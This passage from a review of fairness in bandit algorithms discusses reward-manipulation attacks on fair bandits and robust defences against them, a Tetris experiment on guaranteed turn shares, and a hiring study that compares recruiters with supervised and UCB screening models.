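Grazzi and colleagues tested Fair-Greedy on US census data. In each round, ten candidates from the six largest ethnic groups arrived, and the reward was an estimate of their income. Fair-Greedy selected about the same percentage of candidates from each group, while a greedy and a UCB-type algorithm selected smaller percentages from four of the six. Fair-Greedy's ordinary regret was lower than that of random choice. Giving the algorithm the true weights mattered more than giving it the true spread of rewards.

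### When someone manipulates the rewards

Recorded rewards can be biased without anyone intending it, but sellers and video creators have a reason to influence the ratings or clicks that decide how often the platform shows them. Zhang and Wang study an attacker who can change the recorded rewards by a total of at most C over the run. The attacker knows the true mean rewards and sees each choice before deciding whether to change its reward, so the analysis covers the worst case.

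An attacker needs to alter only a few records to make FairBandits treat an arm unfairly. Suppose arms A and B both succeed half the time, and the attacker changes each of A's failures to a success and each of B's successes to a failure. With δ = 0.05, the confidence intervals separate after about 48 rounds, when each arm has had about 24 pulls and the attacker has altered about 24 records in total. FairBandits then removes B permanently, so B gets almost no pulls in a run of a million rounds. The regret is still zero because B is as good as A.

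A smaller δ offers little protection. With δ at one in a million, the intervals separate after about 97 rounds, and the attacker has to alter about 48 records. If δ shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the run, the number of records the attacker must alter grows with the logarithm of that length, while the number of unfair rounds grows in proportion to it.

The attack needs only a few false records because early averages rest on few pulls, so each record can change them substantially. Its effect lasts because removal is permanent. A platform that monitored only its total reward would not notice a problem.

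Zhang and Wang prove a result of this kind for their algorithm with smooth reward functions, which keeps a separate active set for each small region of contexts. They assume that two arms are tied in some region, for example two creators who appeal equally to one kind of viewer. An attacker who tampers only with early rewards from that region can make the algorithm drop one of the two arms there. The required budget C grows only as a power of ln T. The algorithm then chooses unfairly whenever a viewer from that region arrives, which happens in a constant fraction of rounds, while its regret keeps the same order as without an attack. This cannot happen in their linear setting, because two different linear functions are equal only along a thin boundary.

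An attacker can also target the better of two arms. If B succeeded 60% of the time, similar tampering would reduce the FairBandits platform's expected reward by 0.1 per round, or about 100,000 over a million rounds. Zhang and Wang prove that an attacker with a similarly small budget can make both their linear algorithm and their smooth one unfair in a constant fraction of rounds and raise their regret to the order of T.

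### Widening the intervals to allow for tampering

If an attacker can change the rewards by at most C in total, an average over n pulls can move by at most C/n. An algorithm given C can therefore widen each interval by C/n on both sides, so that the interval again contains the true mean with the promised probability.

Suppose the means of two arms differ by g. The extra widths keep the intervals overlapping until 2C/n falls below g, which takes about 2C/g pulls of the worse arm. Each of those pulls loses g, so the loss from widening the intervals is about 2C, whatever the size of g.

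Zhang and Wang's robust linear algorithm works on the same principle. It makes the initial random phase longer by a multiple of C, and it treats two arms as linked if their predictions in round t differ by at most

C_b × √(ln T / t) + κ × C/t

where C_b and κ are constants. The first term is the threshold of the original algorithm. The algorithm then keeps the fairness guarantee of the original even under attack. Its regret is of order log² T + C, and no algorithm with the same fairness guarantee can achieve a lower order.

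Smooth rewards are harder to protect because an attacker can concentrate tampering on one small neighborhood of contexts. The robust version uses longer phases, averages over wider neighborhoods and requires larger gaps between arms before favoring one. With smoothness β = 2, α = 1 (near-ties are uncommon) and a million rounds, a tampering budget of 200 adds regret of order 200 when contexts have two features, but about 7,700 when they have five.

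Both robust algorithms need to know C in advance. A platform that sets it too low loses the guarantee, and one that sets it too high keeps choosing at random for longer than necessary. Zhang and Wang suggest replacing C with an estimate that changes over time, but they have no proof that this works.

They repeated their wine-broker test, with 6,497 wines and three agents, but this time an attacker set the recorded rewards of the economy and premium agents to zero until the attack budget ran out. This made the mid-range agent look better than it was. The table gives averages over ten random orders of the wines. A decision counts as unfair if an agent was more likely to be selected than another agent whose true reward for that wine was at least as high, again ignoring differences below 0.01.

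| Algorithm | Regret, no attack | Unfair decisions, no attack | Regret, attack | Unfair decisions, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-type, linear | 667 | 693 | 2,770 | 3,640 |
| Fair, linear | 1,077 | 168 | 2,737 | 3,409 |
| Robust and fair, linear | not reported | not reported | 1,775 | 251 |
| Fair, smooth | 764 | 135 | 2,606 | 2,895 |
| Robust and fair, smooth | not reported | not reported | 1,620 | 239 |
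| Random choice | 2,147 | 0 | 2,147 | 0 |

Under attack, the fair linear algorithm made unfair decisions in more than half of the rounds, and its regret was higher than that of random choice. The robust version avoided most of the unfair decisions, but its regret was only 17% below that of random choice. A platform would have noticed the attack because it raised regret as well as unfairness, so the test isn't an example of hidden unfairness.

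As in the test without an attack, the experiment's constants are far from those in the theorems. For three agents and eleven features, the theorem's κ is above 20,000, but the experiment used 0.01. With the theorem's constants, even a budget of 1 would have made all 6,497 rounds random.

### When the share of turns affects performance

A record can also mislead if the way an algorithm treats people changes how well they perform. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which this may have happened. Pairs of strangers played a shared game of Tetris, aiming for the highest team score. In each of 30 turns, a UCB algorithm decided which player would place the next seven pieces, while guaranteeing each player a minimum share of the turns. The minimum was 25%, 33% or 50%, and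 the analysis covered 282 participants.

Claure and colleagues expected higher minimum shares to lower the team's score, because the weaker player would get more turns. The scores did not differ significantly, and the median score was higher with a higher minimum. The weaker players tended to score less per turn when their guaranteed share was smaller, possibly because they made less effort. If so, a player's average depends partly on how many turns the algorithm gives them. A player who gets fewer turns does worse, and the lower score then seems to justify the smaller share. The overlap rule assumes fixed means, so its guarantee would not cover this case. Claure and colleagues say that the pattern needs further study, and they identified the weaker player only after the game, from the same scores.

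The main result was that weaker players trusted the system more with a 33% minimum than with a 25% minimum (p = 0.037). Their trust was also higher at 50% than at 25%, but not significantly (p = 0.061). Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the three minimums. The 25% minimum was the only one under which weaker players rated their own treatment as less fair than stronger players did (3.97 against 4.82 on a seven-point scale). One participant wrote that giving the better player more turns "makes sense but was why it felt unfair."

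The participants received a dollar for a short game with nothing else at stake. No group played without a minimum share, because in pilot runs the 25% minimum had divided the turns much as having no minimum did. The experiment did not include the overlap rule, but the 50% minimum is the closest match to it, because with δ = 0.05 and only 30 turns, FairBandits would have tossed a coin on every turn.

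### Hiring records

The largest study with real records uses a human judgment as the reward. *Hiring as Exploration* analyzes 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs such as consulting and data science, from January 2016 to April 2019. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and about 10% of the interviews led to a hire. The researchers define an applicant's quality as the chance that, if interviewed, they would receive an offer and accept it.

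They compare the recruiters' choices with those of two algorithms. Both algorithms learned from the applications of 2016 and 2017 and kept updating as they screened later ones. A standard supervised model picks the applicants with the highest predicted quality, and a UCB algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to that prediction.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Estimated share of those chosen who would be hired |
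|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The supervised model cut their share of interviews by more than half, whereas the UCB algorithm more than doubled it. The UCB algorithm's picks were still far more likely to be hired than the recruiters' picks. Exploring lowered the hiring rate by five percentage points compared with the supervised model. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithms, the shares of Black, Hispanic and female applicants still rose above the recruiters' level.

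Neither algorithm made real decisions, and both could learn only from choices that matched a real interview. The company never interviewed most of the applicants the algorithms would have chosen, so the researchers estimated their chances from interviewed applicants with similar records. This works only if the recruiters had no useful information that the data lack, which is plausible here because they never met the applicants and saw largely the same information. The researchers could also check this assumption, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Applicants who got past strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those who got past lenient ones, which suggests that the recruiters were not spotting hidden quality. The same comparison showed that, among borderline applicants, those with high UCB scores were more likely to be hired.

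A more basic limit is how quality is defined. If the company's interviewers underrate some group, the recorded reward is too low for that group, and the algorithm learns to imitate the interviewers. Job performance ratings and promotions would be a better test, but the researchers have them for only a small number of hires. Among those hires, the algorithms' scores were more positively related to later performance than those of a model trained to imitate the recruiters.

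The study is evidence that exploring can help underrepresented applicants without selecting weaker applicants than recruiters do, but it does not show how well a lottery among applicants with overlapping intervals would have worked.

There is little evidence that companies use bandit algorithms for hiring. The researchers found no reports of it in industry surveys from 2018 and 2020, and they believe that most commercial hiring tools rely on supervised learning. But companies rarely disclose how their tools work, and the surveys are now several years old. Schumann and colleagues, and Zhang and Wang, studied the overlap rule using simulated rewards and existing datasets, and neither paper describes a company or public body using it for real decisions.
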